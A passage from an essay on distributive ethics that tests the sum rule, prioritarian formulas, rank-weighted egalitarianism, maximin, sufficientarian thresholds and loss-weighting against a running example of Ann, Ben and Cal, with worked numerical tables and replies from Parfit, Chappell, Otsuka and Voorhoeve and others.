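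Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't need the comparison. It starts with a separate ranking for each person, based on what is good for that person. It assumes that we should follow these rankings when they agree, and that they and the overall ranking all satisfy expected utility theory. His impartial observer is easier to criticise, because she treats Ann's life and Cal's life as two things that might happen to her. Nagel objected to Rawls's veil of ignorance on the same ground. If the observer turns out to be Ann, the bad life she risked never happens to her, but Cal still has to live it. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, is more favourable to the observer, because he thinks that asking what everyone would prefer if they didn't know who they were respects their separateness better than asking which outcome contains more goodness. Nagel's point still seems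 right, because the observer's willingness to take a one-third chance of being Cal gives Cal no obvious reason to accept his one point under Q.

Steuwer distinguishes objections to the reasons people give for utilitarianism from objections to its verdicts. The charge of fusing people into one is an objection to the reasons. It works against Smart and the sympathetic spectator, but a rule can be correct even if some people have argued for it badly. Rawls allowed that his argument up to that point had not ruled out separate people adopting some form of utilitarianism in a fair agreement.

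### Treating people as containers of value

Another complaint is that utilitarians care about welfare and treat people only as containers for it. On this view, losing a person would not matter as long as others gained all the welfare that person would have had.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, illustrates the complaint with Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poison victims. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, but he thinks utilitarians can avoid it.

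Connie has only one basic desire, for as much total welfare as possible, and she values each victim only as a contributor to it. Chappell describes another kind of utilitarian, who has a separate and equally strong desire for each person's welfare. This utilitarian would be torn between the victims, because saving either means losing something she wanted for its own sake. She would still harm one person to give another a greater benefit, but she would regret the harm for the first person's sake. In Chappell's terms, the benefit outweighs the harm without cancelling it. Money is different, because nobody who spends $5 to make $10 regrets losing the $5.

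It is harder to have separate desires for people we have never heard of, such as most of the 20,000 commuters. Chappell replies that a general concern for strangers can stand in for the desires we would have if we knew about each of them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar thought Chappell was attacking a straw man. He argued that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so it makes no sense to value the total for its own sake and each person's share only as a means to it. Chappell (2018) replies in *Constitutive Instrumentality* with the example of a foot massage. If you don't care which foot gets the massage, you want a certain kind of pleasure in general, and either foot will do. Chappell argues that this attitude makes sense and that Connie has the same attitude towards people, so her mistake is moral, not a confusion about what totals are.

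Lazar also objects that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do rather than our attitudes. He imagines the manager of a nature reserve who culls some kangaroos so that the rest won't starve. It would be callous to feel nothing about the deaths, but Lazar thinks the manager may trade off kangaroos' lives in a way we may not trade off people's. He also points out that some burdens within a life are justified without being cancelled, such as getting up at all hours to house-train a puppy. If so, the difference between outweighing and cancelling can't be what makes trade-offs between people special.

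Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, replies that if each kangaroo's death is regrettable, then kangaroos aren't mere containers either. As an example of a trade-off within a life, he supposes that you have a mild headache today, expect a similar one tomorrow, and have only one pill. It seems reasonable not to care which day you take it. But he grants that someone who becomes a human rights lawyer instead of a struggling artist may be right to do so and still regret giving up art. He concludes that philosophers shouldn't exaggerate the contrast between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between people.

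Chappell has a good answer to the charge that utilitarians treat people as containers, but Lazar is right that it doesn't settle the practical dispute. Connie and Chappell's better utilitarian make the same choices. Both would move from R to Q, leaving Cal with one point whether or not anyone regretted it. Chappell accepts this and says critics may still argue that utilitarians choose wrongly, as long as they don't assume that weighing people's interests against each other means treating people as containers.

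Steuwer objects that if regret were enough, people would be separate only in the way that great paintings are. An art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can regret the loss. Unlike a painting, a person can demand a justification from whoever harms him. This difference is important, but it doesn't show which justifications are good enough. A utilitarian can tell Cal that Ann stood to gain more than three times what he lost. To reject that answer, we need a further reason why the comparison shouldn't determine what we do.

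### Losses that nobody makes up for

Nozick's complaint suggests such a reason. He wrote that a person sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". The dentist's patient is later free of toothache, but nothing makes up for Cal's loss when we choose Q over R.

But nothing makes up for Ann's loss if we choose R over Q. She gives up ten points so that Cal can have three. If an uncompensated loss were enough to rule out an option, we would again allow only Pareto improvements on the status quo, and everyone would have a veto. Steuwer agrees that this would be implausible, because morality would never require anyone to make even a small sacrifice for others. Chappell and Meissner quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts some uncompensated losses. They also credit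 David Brink with noticing that the wealthy must often make uncompensated sacrifices under Rawls's own theory.

According to Steuwer, Brink thinks a rule against uncompensated sacrifice belongs in a theory of self-interest. Self-interest gives me reason to give something up only if I get enough back, but morality is supposed to give me reasons to help people even when I don't get enough back.

Nozick could reply that he objects only to harming some people to benefit others, and that Ann has no complaint if we merely fail to give her ten points. He would then need to argue that harms matter more than missed benefits, and explain how to tell them apart. His reply would also be about how we may treat people, so someone could accept it and still think that Q is the better outcome.

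### Whether suffering adds up across people

The writer C. S. Lewis attacked adding more directly in *The Problem of Pain* (1940). He argued that when two people each have a toothache, nobody feels a pain twice as bad. He inferred that once one person suffers as much as anyone can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could. John Taurek later used a similar idea to argue that we need not save a larger group instead of a smaller one.

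Lewis was right that nobody feels the combined pain, but two toothaches can be worse than one without anybody feeling both. The second toothache is bad because it hurts the second person. Lewis's conclusion also implies that if one person is already suffering as much as possible, torturing a second person just as severely adds no suffering to the world.

Steuwer makes the more careful claim that a short, minor pain for each of fifty people is not the same as a pain fifty times as intense for one person. Utilitarians can often agree, because a pain fifty times as intense may reduce someone's welfare by much more than fifty times as much. The disagreement arises when the fifty small losses of welfare add up to the same amount as the large one. The sum rule then implies that they are equally bad, and Steuwer thinks this overlooks that nobody in the larger group faces anything like the single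 person's loss.

In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell (2025) claims that only people who add up welfare fully respect separateness. He compares caring about people to wanting things. If I want chocolate but lose interest after eating fudge, I probably just wanted something sweet. If I want each of two things for its own sake, I'll prefer getting both to getting one. Similarly, if I care about each of five people separately, I'll want all five to survive more than I want just one to. He concludes that someone who thinks the number of deaths makes no difference, because an innocent person dies either way, is treating the victims as interchangeable, which is the mistake critics attribute to utilitarians.

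Chappell compares two people. Aggregating Amy wants each person to flourish. Generic Jim wants only what the maximin rule recommends, that the worst-off position be as good as possible, so he stops caring about a person's suffering once he finds someone worse off. Chappell can't see how anyone could think Jim is the better person.

Amy seems better than Jim, but few opponents of adding have to be like him. Someone who follows Nagel can care about each person separately, consider everybody's complaint, and conclude that we should act on the most serious one. They can even agree that five deaths are worse than one while denying that adding up harms determines what we owe each person.

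Chappell's argument also doesn't show that we should add up welfare itself. Suppose Amy's concern for each person depends on the logarithm of that person's welfare, so that she cares more about giving a point to someone who has few. Her concern for Cal still doesn't depend on how Ann is doing, and she still wants everyone to flourish, but she now prefers R to Q. Chappell gets the sum rule only by assuming that Amy's desires give every point equal weight, and separateness alone doesn't require that.

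### Adding and distribution

The choice between Q and R involves little adding, since there is only one gain and one loss. Anyone who prefers R gives Cal's loss more weight than its size alone would justify, perhaps because he has so little. Their objection is that the sum rule ignores distribution, which was also part of Rawls's objection. He found it striking that, for a utilitarian, how a total is divided among people matters only indirectly.

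Hirose argues that no interpretation of separateness gives grounds for rejecting aggregation. He mentions a formula for two people that takes half their total welfare and subtracts a quarter of the gap between them. For Ann and Cal, it ranks Q first with 4.75, followed by R with 4.5 and S with 3.75. If we subtract three-tenths of the gap instead, R comes first with 4.4 and Q scores 4. The formula combines different people's welfare and is sensitive to who has it.

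However, Hirose uses "aggregation" very broadly. As Mendola (2015) explains in a review of *Moral Aggregation*, Hirose's term covers methods that consider inequality or unfairness as well as the sum of welfare, but not maximin. So Hirose's defence of aggregation is not a defence of the sum rule, and he doesn't claim that utilitarianism captures separateness best.

Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, likewise argues that a theory can add up people's benefits and still respect their separateness if it gives priority to the worse off. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, adds that the objection doesn't apply to consequentialists who count a fair distribution as good in itself. He thinks separateness raises the question of when we may add different people's interests but doesn't answer it. He himself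 holds that we may do so in some cases but not all.

Some philosophers doubt that giving extra weight to the worse off is enough to answer the objection. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that such a view ignores the distinction between persons much as utilitarianism does. *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that a view concerned only with how unequal outcomes are can't explain why trade-offs between people differ from trade-offs within a life. It finds more promise in views that also consider whether people had unequal prospects, or that compare their competing claims. But *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) replies that the case against priority relies on intuitions about the worse off that have nothing to do with separateness, and that Nagel appealed to equality to defend comparing people's claims one pair at a time.

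Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks the usual versions of the objection are too easy on consequentialists, because they target parts of the theory that a consequentialist can change. She looks for a stronger version in how consequentialism determines what we should do. Weights are easy to change, but changing them doesn't satisfy everyone who objects to the road. Suppose an official counts the residents' losses five times over because the residents are poor. The twelve losses then come to 60,000 units, far more than the 20,000 units the commuters gain. But if the road served 70,000 commuters, their gains would again outweigh the losses, and a larger weight would only raise the number of commuters needed.

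Someone who thinks no number of ten-minute savings could justify an eviction is therefore objecting to adding itself. They may be right, but they can't show it just by pointing out that the commuters and the residents are different people. The people who benefit and the people evicted would also be different if eviction were the only way to save a million lives.

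## Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

Someone who objects to the sum rule because it ignores distribution can still add up welfare. They can accept every welfare level in our table but change the formula so that a point counts for more when it goes to a person who has few points.

### The Pigou-Dalton principle

The mildest requirement of this kind is the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the British economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. According to the principle, a transfer from someone who has more of a good to someone who has less makes the outcome better, as long as it affects nobody else and meets two conditions. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, requires that the recipient gain exactly what the giver loses and that the recipient not end up with more than the giver.

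If the good is welfare and we could move three points of it from Ann to Cal under S, they would go from 9 and 2 to 6 and 5. The total would still be 16, so the two outcomes are equally good under the sum rule, but the second is better under the Pigou-Dalton principle. The principle goes beyond Bentham's argument for giving money to the poor, because the three points do as much good for Cal as they did for Ann.

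The principle doesn't rank Q, S and R, even if we combine it with the strong Pareto principle and symmetry between persons. Moving from Q to R takes ten points from Ann and gives Cal three, so seven points are lost, and the principle covers only transfers that keep the total the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger principle, on which a leaky transfer is still an improvement if the giver loses and the recipient gains the same fraction of what each had. Ann loses five-eighths of her points when we move from Q to R, so Cal would need to gain only five-eighths of his single point. He gains three points, so R is better than Q. The same reasoning puts R above S and S above Q. But anyone who accepts this principle must think it worth taking ten points from Ann to give Cal five-eighths of a point, and few people would grant that without further argument.

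### Prioritarianism

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, express it as a formula for scoring outcomes:

W = *g*(w₁) + *g*(w₂) + … + *g*(wₙ)

Here w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second person's, and so on. The function *g* is strictly increasing, so extra welfare always raises the score, and strictly concave, so each extra point raises it by less than the point before. Square roots and logarithms both have these properties.

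| Option | Ann, Ben, Cal | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 16, 5, 1 | 22 | 7.24 | 4.38 |
| S | 9, 5, 2 | 16 | 6.65 | 4.50 |
| R | 6, 5, 4 | 15 | 6.69 | 4.79 |

Both versions give Cal priority over Ann, but a different option comes out best under each. When we move from R to Q, Cal falls from four points to one and Ann rises from six to sixteen. With square roots, Cal's loss counts as 1 and Ann's gain as about 1.55, so Q is better. With logarithms, his loss counts as about 1.39 and her gain as about 0.98, so R is better. Logarithms give more priority to people with little than square roots do. A tiny benefit to someone with one point counts four times as much as the same benefit to someone with sixteen with square roots, and sixteen times as much with logarithms.

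Economists often use a family of functions in which a single number, γ, sets the degree of priority. For any γ other than 1, *g*(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ). The sum rule corresponds to γ = 0, square roots to γ = ½, and logarithms to γ = 1. As γ rises, the ranking changes three times.

| Value of γ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.43 | Q, S, R |
| Between about 0.43 and 0.78 | Q, R, S |
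| Between about 0.78 and 0.91 | R, Q, S |
| More than about 0.91 | R, S, Q |

So agreeing that the worse off should have priority doesn't settle the conflict between Ann and Cal, because it doesn't tell us how much priority to give. Derek Parfit, who did the most to distinguish this view from egalitarianism, accepted this. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), he says that sufficient benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that we have to use our judgement about what is sufficient.

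Parfit's "Divided World" example shows how much depends on that judgement. Two halves of humanity don't know about each other. Either people in one half have 100 points each and people in the other have 200, or everyone has 140. Parfit says a prioritarian could prefer the second outcome, because the gain of 40 goes to people who are worse off than those who lose 60. But this preference requires giving more priority to the worse off than logarithms do. Adding logarithms amounts to ranking by the product, and the first outcome has the higher product (100 × 200 = 20,000, compared with 140 × 140 = 19,600).

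Parfit compared priority with diminishing marginal utility. On his view, extra welfare does less to make an outcome better the more welfare a person already has. Diminishing marginal utility is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, such as the disabled person in our earlier example, whereas priority is a moral claim and has no exceptions because it already takes into account how much each person benefits.

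Some critics doubt that the moral claim makes sense. If we follow Broome and use gambles to define how much better one outcome is for Ann than another, then saying that benefits to Cal improve the outcome more may just mean that they are larger benefits. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that if we couldn't distinguish the size of a benefit from how much it improves the outcome, egalitarians couldn't disagree with utilitarians either. He assumes that we can make this distinction, without trying to prove it. The distinction seems to make sense in the case of Nagel's two children, where people can say that the healthy child would gain more and still think that the disabled child's gain matters more.

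### Caring about relative position

Egalitarians may also want to help Cal more than Ann, but because they think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Parfit explains the difference with an analogy. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian thinks a benefit to Cal matters more because of how little he has, and would think so even if Ann had never been born.

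One way to make egalitarianism precise is to rank people from worst off to best off and give each position a weight, with the largest weight for the worst off. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, R scores 5 × 4 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 41, Q scores 36 and S scores 34. A formula like this satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, and it also satisfies the strong Pareto principle if every weight is positive. The two-person formula that Hirose mentions, half the total minus a quarter of the gap, is an example, with weights of ¾ for the worse-off person and ¼ for the better-off person.

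How much extra weight the worse off get matters here too. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 still favour them, but they give Q 29 points, R 28 and S 25.

People who care about both equality and total welfare can easily contradict themselves if they don't use a formula. *Measure of Morality* (Wei 2026) describes three outcomes for two people, with welfare levels of (5, 9) in A, (6, 6) in B and (6, 7) in C. We may think that B is better than A because it is equal, that C is better than B because one person gains and nobody loses, and that A is better than C because neither is equal and A has a larger total. These judgments go in a circle. If we multiply the worse-off person's welfare by 5 and add the better-off person's, A, B and C score 34, 36 and 37, so on that formula the last judgment is mistaken.

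### Whether Ben may influence the verdict

Ben has five points under every option. If we add square roots or logarithms of welfare, he contributes the same amount to every score, so we can choose between Q and R without knowing how well off he is. This property, called separability, holds when the ranking of two outcomes never depends on the welfare of people who are equally well off in both. With rank weights, Ben's level can change whether Q or R ranks higher.

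| Ben's welfare under both options | Score for Q | Score for R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 18 |
| 5 | 36 | 41 |
| 20 | 73 | 58 |

If Ben has five points, Ann is the best off, so her gain of ten has a weight of 1 and Cal's loss of three has a weight of 5. If Ben has twenty points, Ann is in the middle and her gain has a weight of 3, which is enough to make Q better, even though Ann's and Cal's points are the same in both cases.

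An egalitarian can defend this result, because they care about how people stand relative to one another and Ben's welfare affects where Ann stands. But the result is harder to accept when Ben has no connection with the other two. Parfit thinks that if inequality is bad in itself, it should be bad wherever and whenever people live, which would make it bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. We might then need to know how well off the hunter-gatherers were before we could decide between Ann and Cal.

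Egalitarians could count only inequality between people who know of one another or belong to the same community. But Parfit points out that these are also the cases where inequality produces envy, domination and other bad effects. He suspects that people who restrict the view this way are really objecting to those effects or to social injustice.

Adler notes that separability and the Pigou-Dalton principle are logically independent. The sum rule satisfies separability but not the Pigou-Dalton principle, and rank weights do the reverse. A prioritarian needs both, but Adler thinks the case for the Pigou-Dalton principle alone is stronger than the case for both.

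### Levelling down

Suppose that, starting from S, a disease reduces Ann and Ben to two points each. Everyone is now equal, but nobody is better off. If inequality is bad in itself, as egalitarians believe, this result must be better in one way. A prioritarian doesn't have to say so, because the change only takes welfare away. Parfit calls this problem for egalitarians the levelling-down objection, and his example is making sighted people blind without helping anyone who is already blind.

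Few egalitarians think that levelling down makes things better overall. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the outcome (2, 2, 2) scores 18, compared with 34 for S. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderate" if they think that an increase in inequality is never worse overall when it is worse for nobody. Moderates can still object to increases that make someone worse off. For example, they may think that half the people having 100 points and half having 200 is better than everyone having 100, but that half having 70 and half having 200 is worse. Weights of 5 for the worse-off half and 1 for the better-off half give this ranking, with scores of 600 for the equal outcome, 700 for the first unequal one and 550 for the second.

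Moderates therefore avoid the absurd verdict, but Parfit thinks the objection still applies to them, because we should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons even if its verdicts are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is hard to see how economists could build this objection into their models, which represent overall rankings but not the reasons for them.

Egalitarians have answered in several ways. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. He adds that we accept other ideals on which an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. For instance, it may be bad if the worst mass murderers fare better than saints, even if this isn't bad for any of them. Parfit replies that he never assumed an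 outcome has to be better for someone to be better in some way. He only finds it incredible that a misfortune that leaves everyone equally badly off could make the outcome better in any way.

Another answer is that inequality is bad for the people at the bottom, so levelling down benefits them. This is plausible when they know about the people above them and suffer from envy or a loss of self-respect. But to defend the view that inequality is bad in itself, the answer would have to apply even when inequality has no effects. Parfit considers Europe and America before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. The answer implies that if people in America had been better off, a disaster there would have improved the lives of Europeans who had never heard of them, which seems false.

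A third group of egalitarians says we should aim for equality because people have a right to equal shares or because unequal treatment is unfair, not because equality makes outcomes better. The objection doesn't apply to them, but a consequentialist can't hold their view.

Parfit concluded that the objection has great force but isn't decisive. That seems right, because Temkin's position is consistent and some people find it plausible on reflection. The objection also has no bearing on the choice between Q and R, because Cal is better off under R and so choosing R isn't levelling down.

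### Maximin and leximin

As we saw, maximin, which ranks options only by how the worst-off person fares, favours R. It also ranks S and the earlier option T equally, because Cal has two points in both, even though T gives Ann one more point than S and leaves no one with less.

Leximin fixes this by comparing the second worst off when the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, then the third, and so on until there is a difference. It ranks T above S because they differ only at the top. Leximin satisfies the strong Pareto principle, Pigou-Dalton and separability. Adler and Holtug exclude it from prioritarianism by also requiring continuity, which means roughly that very small changes in people's welfare can't reverse a clear ranking.

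The main objection to both rules is that the smallest gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to everyone else. Compare Q with an outcome in which Cal has 1.01 points and Ann and Ben have two each. Both rules favour the second outcome, although Ann loses fourteen points, Ben loses three, and Cal gains a hundredth of a point. They would still favour it if a million people like Ann each lost fourteen points. A very high γ also gives the worst off strong protection, but a large enough loss to Ann and Ben could then outweigh Cal's gain.

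Rawls's version of maximin, which he called the difference principle, is much narrower. It covers only primary goods, and Parfit lists further limits in an appendix to his lecture. The principle applies only to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions. It operates alongside principles that guarantee equal liberties and equality of opportunity, and it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not the single worst-off individual. So it doesn't apply to decisions such as whether a government should build a particular road or which patient a doctor should treat.

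These limits make extreme cases less likely but don't rule them out. The principle would favour a tax system that gave the poorest group an extra penny a year and halved everyone else's income, provided it didn't affect liberties or opportunities.

Rawls also wasn't clear about what to do when a change benefits the better off without affecting the worst off. Suppose two people are equally well off, and we can either leave both as they are or make one better off. Parfit finds three answers in the same part of *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls writes that we should prefer equality unless both people gain, his diagram implies that the two options are equally good, and his claim that the principle is compatible with efficiency implies that the unequal option is better. Parfit thinks Rawls held the last view, because people behind the veil of ignorance want as much as they can get and don't care how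 much others have, so they would not turn down a benefit that harms no one. On this reading, Rawls's principle is a version of the priority view that gives absolute priority to the worst-off group.

### Priority only up to a threshold

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off, even when they have good lives. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that this can mean preferring small benefits for well-off people to substantial benefits for people who are even better off. If a millionaire and a billionaire both have splendid lives, it is hard to see why the millionaire's claim to better wine should be more urgent.

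Sufficientarians respond by limiting priority to people who don't have enough. Harry Frankfurt is the view's best-known defender. A simple version counts each person's welfare only up to some threshold and adds the results. If the threshold is three points, R is best, with 9 to S's 8 and Q's 7. If it is twelve points, Q is best, with 18 to S's 16 and R's 15. The threshold therefore matters as much as the degree of priority does for a prioritarian, and sufficientarians need to explain why welfare stops counting at one level and not another.

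This version also violates the strong Pareto principle, since it would make no difference whether Ann had sixteen points or a thousand. We could use total welfare to break ties, but the results would still be odd near the threshold. If the threshold is three points, raising Cal from 2.9 to 3 matters more than any loss to Ann that leaves her with at least three. And if everyone already has enough, only total welfare decides between outcomes.

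### One child or two

Another objection concerns how prioritarians handle risk. Dennis McKerlie raised an early form of it in 1984, arguing that prioritarianism implausibly requires people to refuse gambles that are good bets for them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve developed the objection in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) and gave a numerical version of it in *Equality versus Priority*, using a variant of Nagel's example. In this variant, the parents of one healthy child and one who will soon be disabled must choose between living in the city and living in a suburb.

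| | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy child's welfare | 60 | 70 |
| Disabled child's welfare | 39 | 30 |
| Sum | 99 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.99 | 13.84 |

The sum rule favours the suburb, while a prioritarian who uses square roots favours the city, as do Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Now suppose there is only one child, Cathy, who has a 50% chance of becoming disabled. Her welfare will be one of the two figures in each column, depending on whether she does. Her expected welfare is 50 points in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so the suburb is the better choice for her. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots still favours the city, because each average is half the earlier total.

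Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is a mistake. If the parents choose the suburb and Cathy becomes disabled, they can tell her they did the best they could for her given what they knew. They couldn't say this to the disabled child in the family with two children, who never stood to gain from the suburb. The prioritarian verdict also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

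Another of their complaints doesn't depend on whether the parents should maximise Cathy's average prospects. Suppose two children, Denise and Edmund, would each have 60 points in the city. In the suburb, there is an even chance that one child will gain somewhat more than ten points and an even chance that one child will lose ten. The risk may be worth taking for Denise's sake if she faces both possibilities, but it is harder to justify if she would get the gain and Edmund would bear the loss. Prioritarians have to treat the two cases alike. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* describes the two faults as insensitivity to prudential justifications and to people's competing claims.

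The second complaint doesn't apply only to prioritarians. In both versions of the case, the possible outcomes contain the same welfare levels with the same probabilities, and the only difference is which person has which level. If we score outcomes with rank weights and average the scores, we can't distinguish the two versions either. Parfit points out that a similar objection applies to people who think inequality is bad in itself. His solution is to give weight to people's prospects as well as to how they end up.

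In reply to the case of Cathy, Parfit argues that we should be cautious when we choose for other people without knowing what they would prefer. A patient could reasonably choose to take some risks that a doctor shouldn't take for them while they are unconscious. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, a prioritarian can respect that choice because autonomy matters too. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* also uses autonomy to explain why choosing for one person differs from resolving a conflict between several people.

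The appeal to caution is weakened by how Otsuka and Voorhoeve define welfare. On their definition, Cathy's prospects are better in the suburb only if someone who cared about her alone, and had thought carefully about the risk, would choose it. The measure of her welfare therefore already includes any caution for her own sake. A prioritarian must say that we should be even more cautious than that, for moral reasons that aren't about what is best for Cathy.

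Parfit also doubts that egalitarians are better placed. Suppose Tom may turn out to have either 10 points or 80, and everyone else has 50. We can either raise him to 20 if he is badly off or to 91 if he is well off. An egalitarian also has a reason to choose the smaller benefit, because it would reduce the gap between Tom and other people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree, and say that their objection applies when we set other people's welfare aside. Parfit also imagines a universe in which either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be happy, so no inequality is possible. He believes we should relieve the possible suffering even if we could add slightly more to the possible happiness. Readers who share this judgment have a reason, unrelated to equality, to give priority to people who are worse off.

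*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter grants that it may disregard the unity of a single person's life, but denies that this is straightforwardly a reason to reject it. We don't need to settle this dispute to choose between Q and R, because that choice involves no risk, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve themselves think that the worse off have stronger claims when people's interests conflict.

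### Priority still adds

Giving more weight to people who are worse off doesn't guarantee that their interests will prevail. Suppose Cal will fall from four points of well-being to one unless we prevent it, but letting him fall will give a tenth of a point to each of many people who have 100 points. On a prioritarian formula, each of those gains adds the same small amount to the score, so enough of them will outweigh Cal's loss.

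| Rule | Number of small gains needed to outweigh Cal's loss |
|---|---|
| Sum | 31 |
| Square roots | 201 |
| Logarithms | 1,387 |
| γ of 2 | 75,076 |
| Maximin or leximin | No number is enough |

Rank weights don't protect Cal either. If we extend the weights of 5, 3 and 1 to larger groups by using the odd numbers, 61 small gains are enough. His weight rises to 123, but the other 61 people's weights add up to 3,721.

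Maximin and leximin protect Cal, but they also let his smallest gain outweigh any loss to the others. People who want to protect him without accepting that result have to question Harsanyi's argument as well as the sum rule. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, considers two arguments for adding people's interests without limit, one of them based on Harsanyi's theorem, and concludes that the most plausible grounds for rejecting them are egalitarian. Rüger thinks sceptics about aggregation should therefore care about equality itself, not only about how badly off each person is.

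## Whether harms count for more than benefits

Cal has four points under R and one under Q. The formulas in the last section give the same result whether he already has four points and would lose three, or has one point and would miss out on three more. Standard consequentialism treats the two cases alike because it compares outcomes, which are the same in both. Many people think the loss matters more. *Blind justice* (Baron, 1995) reports that people are reluctant to harm some to help others, even when the harm is smaller than the benefit.

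This reluctance could come from the idea that losses from the status quo weigh more than gains, or that doing harm is worse than failing to help. These ideas are different. If a flood destroys Cal's house, he suffers a loss but nobody has harmed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from Frances Kamm in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person blocking the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so giving extra weight to losses doesn't favour the one, but it still seems wrong to drive on.

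Some people also think that suffering matters more than happiness, which is a claim about levels of welfare rather than changes in it. Suppose points below zero represent suffering and count double. Raising someone from −3 to −1 counts for four, and lowering someone else from 10 to 7 counts for three, so the gain outweighs a larger loss. This view works like giving priority to people below a threshold, and how it ranks outcomes doesn't depend on where anyone starts.

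### Counting losses double

Suppose losses from the status quo count double, and a society of two people with welfare levels (10, 4) could move to (6, 9). The first person would lose four points, which count as eight, and the second would gain five, so the society should stay at (10, 4). If it instead started at (6, 9) and could move to (10, 4), the second person would lose five points, which count as ten, and the first would gain four, so it should stay at (6, 9). Which outcome is better therefore depends on where the society starts.

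The same thing can happen with Ann and Cal if losses count four times as much as gains. Moving from S to Q gives Ann seven points and takes one from Cal, which counts as four, so we should move. But moving from R to Q gives Ann ten points and takes three from Cal, which count as twelve, so we should stay at R. A welfarist can't accept this as a ranking of outcomes, since it depends on the starting point. Someone could accept it as a rule about what we may do, but the rule would protect a thief's holdings as soon as he had them.

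Losing something may hurt more than never having had it. A utilitarian can agree, since the hurt already counts as a reduction in the person's welfare, and giving the loss extra weight would count the hurt twice. Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022), in *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, found evidence that people think about redistribution in this way. They told participants that a coin flip had given one stranger $5 and another $15, and let them move money between the two. When the strangers didn't know their starting amounts, participants closed about 93% of the gap on average. When the strangers did know, participants closed about 77%. Participants seem to have wanted to spare the richer stranger a disappointment. If they had cared about the status quo itself, we would expect them to protect it in both versions.

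Counting such feelings can still be unfair to people who have never had much. Charité and colleagues mention Gunnar Myrdal's 1940s study of race relations in the United States, in which white Southerners defended inequality by saying that Black people were used to living on little. But these feelings don't always favour the status quo over time. People get used to having less, and they may become more attached to a high income the longer they have it. A government that considered both effects might have reason to redistribute early.

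### Choosing a baseline

It can also be unclear what counts as a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group was told that the first response would "save 200", and 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group was told that 400 would die under the first response, and only 22% preferred it, although the outcomes were the same.

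We could set the baseline by asking what would happen if the agent did nothing, a test Kamm uses to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. But the weight we give people's interests could then depend on how a law was drafted. Suppose a tax cut for the rich expires tonight unless parliament renews it. On this test, letting it expire imposes no loss on the rich, whereas repealing an otherwise identical permanent tax cut would.

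A fixed baseline gives a consistent ranking. If we measure both people's gains and losses from seven points and count losses double, (10, 4) scores 3 − 6 = −3 and (6, 9) scores −2 + 2 = 0, so (6, 9) is better whichever outcome we start from. But a point then counts double for anyone with fewer than seven, whether or not they have lost anything, which gives priority to the worse off. We could instead give each person a different baseline, such as what they are entitled to, but this would break the symmetry between persons, and we would need a theory of entitlement before we could measure a loss.

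### Minimising the largest complaint

Another approach compares what each person gets with the best they could have had. It comes from the work of Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. On the simplest version, a person's complaint against an option is how much worse it is for them than their best option, and we should choose the option that makes the largest complaint as small as possible.

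| Option | Ann's complaint | Ben's complaint | Cal's complaint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This rule picks Q, whereas maximin picks R. Neither rule adds up different people's interests, but this one takes into account how much Ann would lose. In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve illustrates its appeal with a council that can either improve a park or remove a wall that blocks a resident's sea view. The resident would have 79 points if the council removed the wall and 49 otherwise. A neighbour who walks his dog in the park would have 52 points if the council improved it and 48 otherwise. Maximin favours the park because the worst-off person would then have 49 points rather than 48, even though the resident would forgo 30 points so that the neighbour could gain 4.

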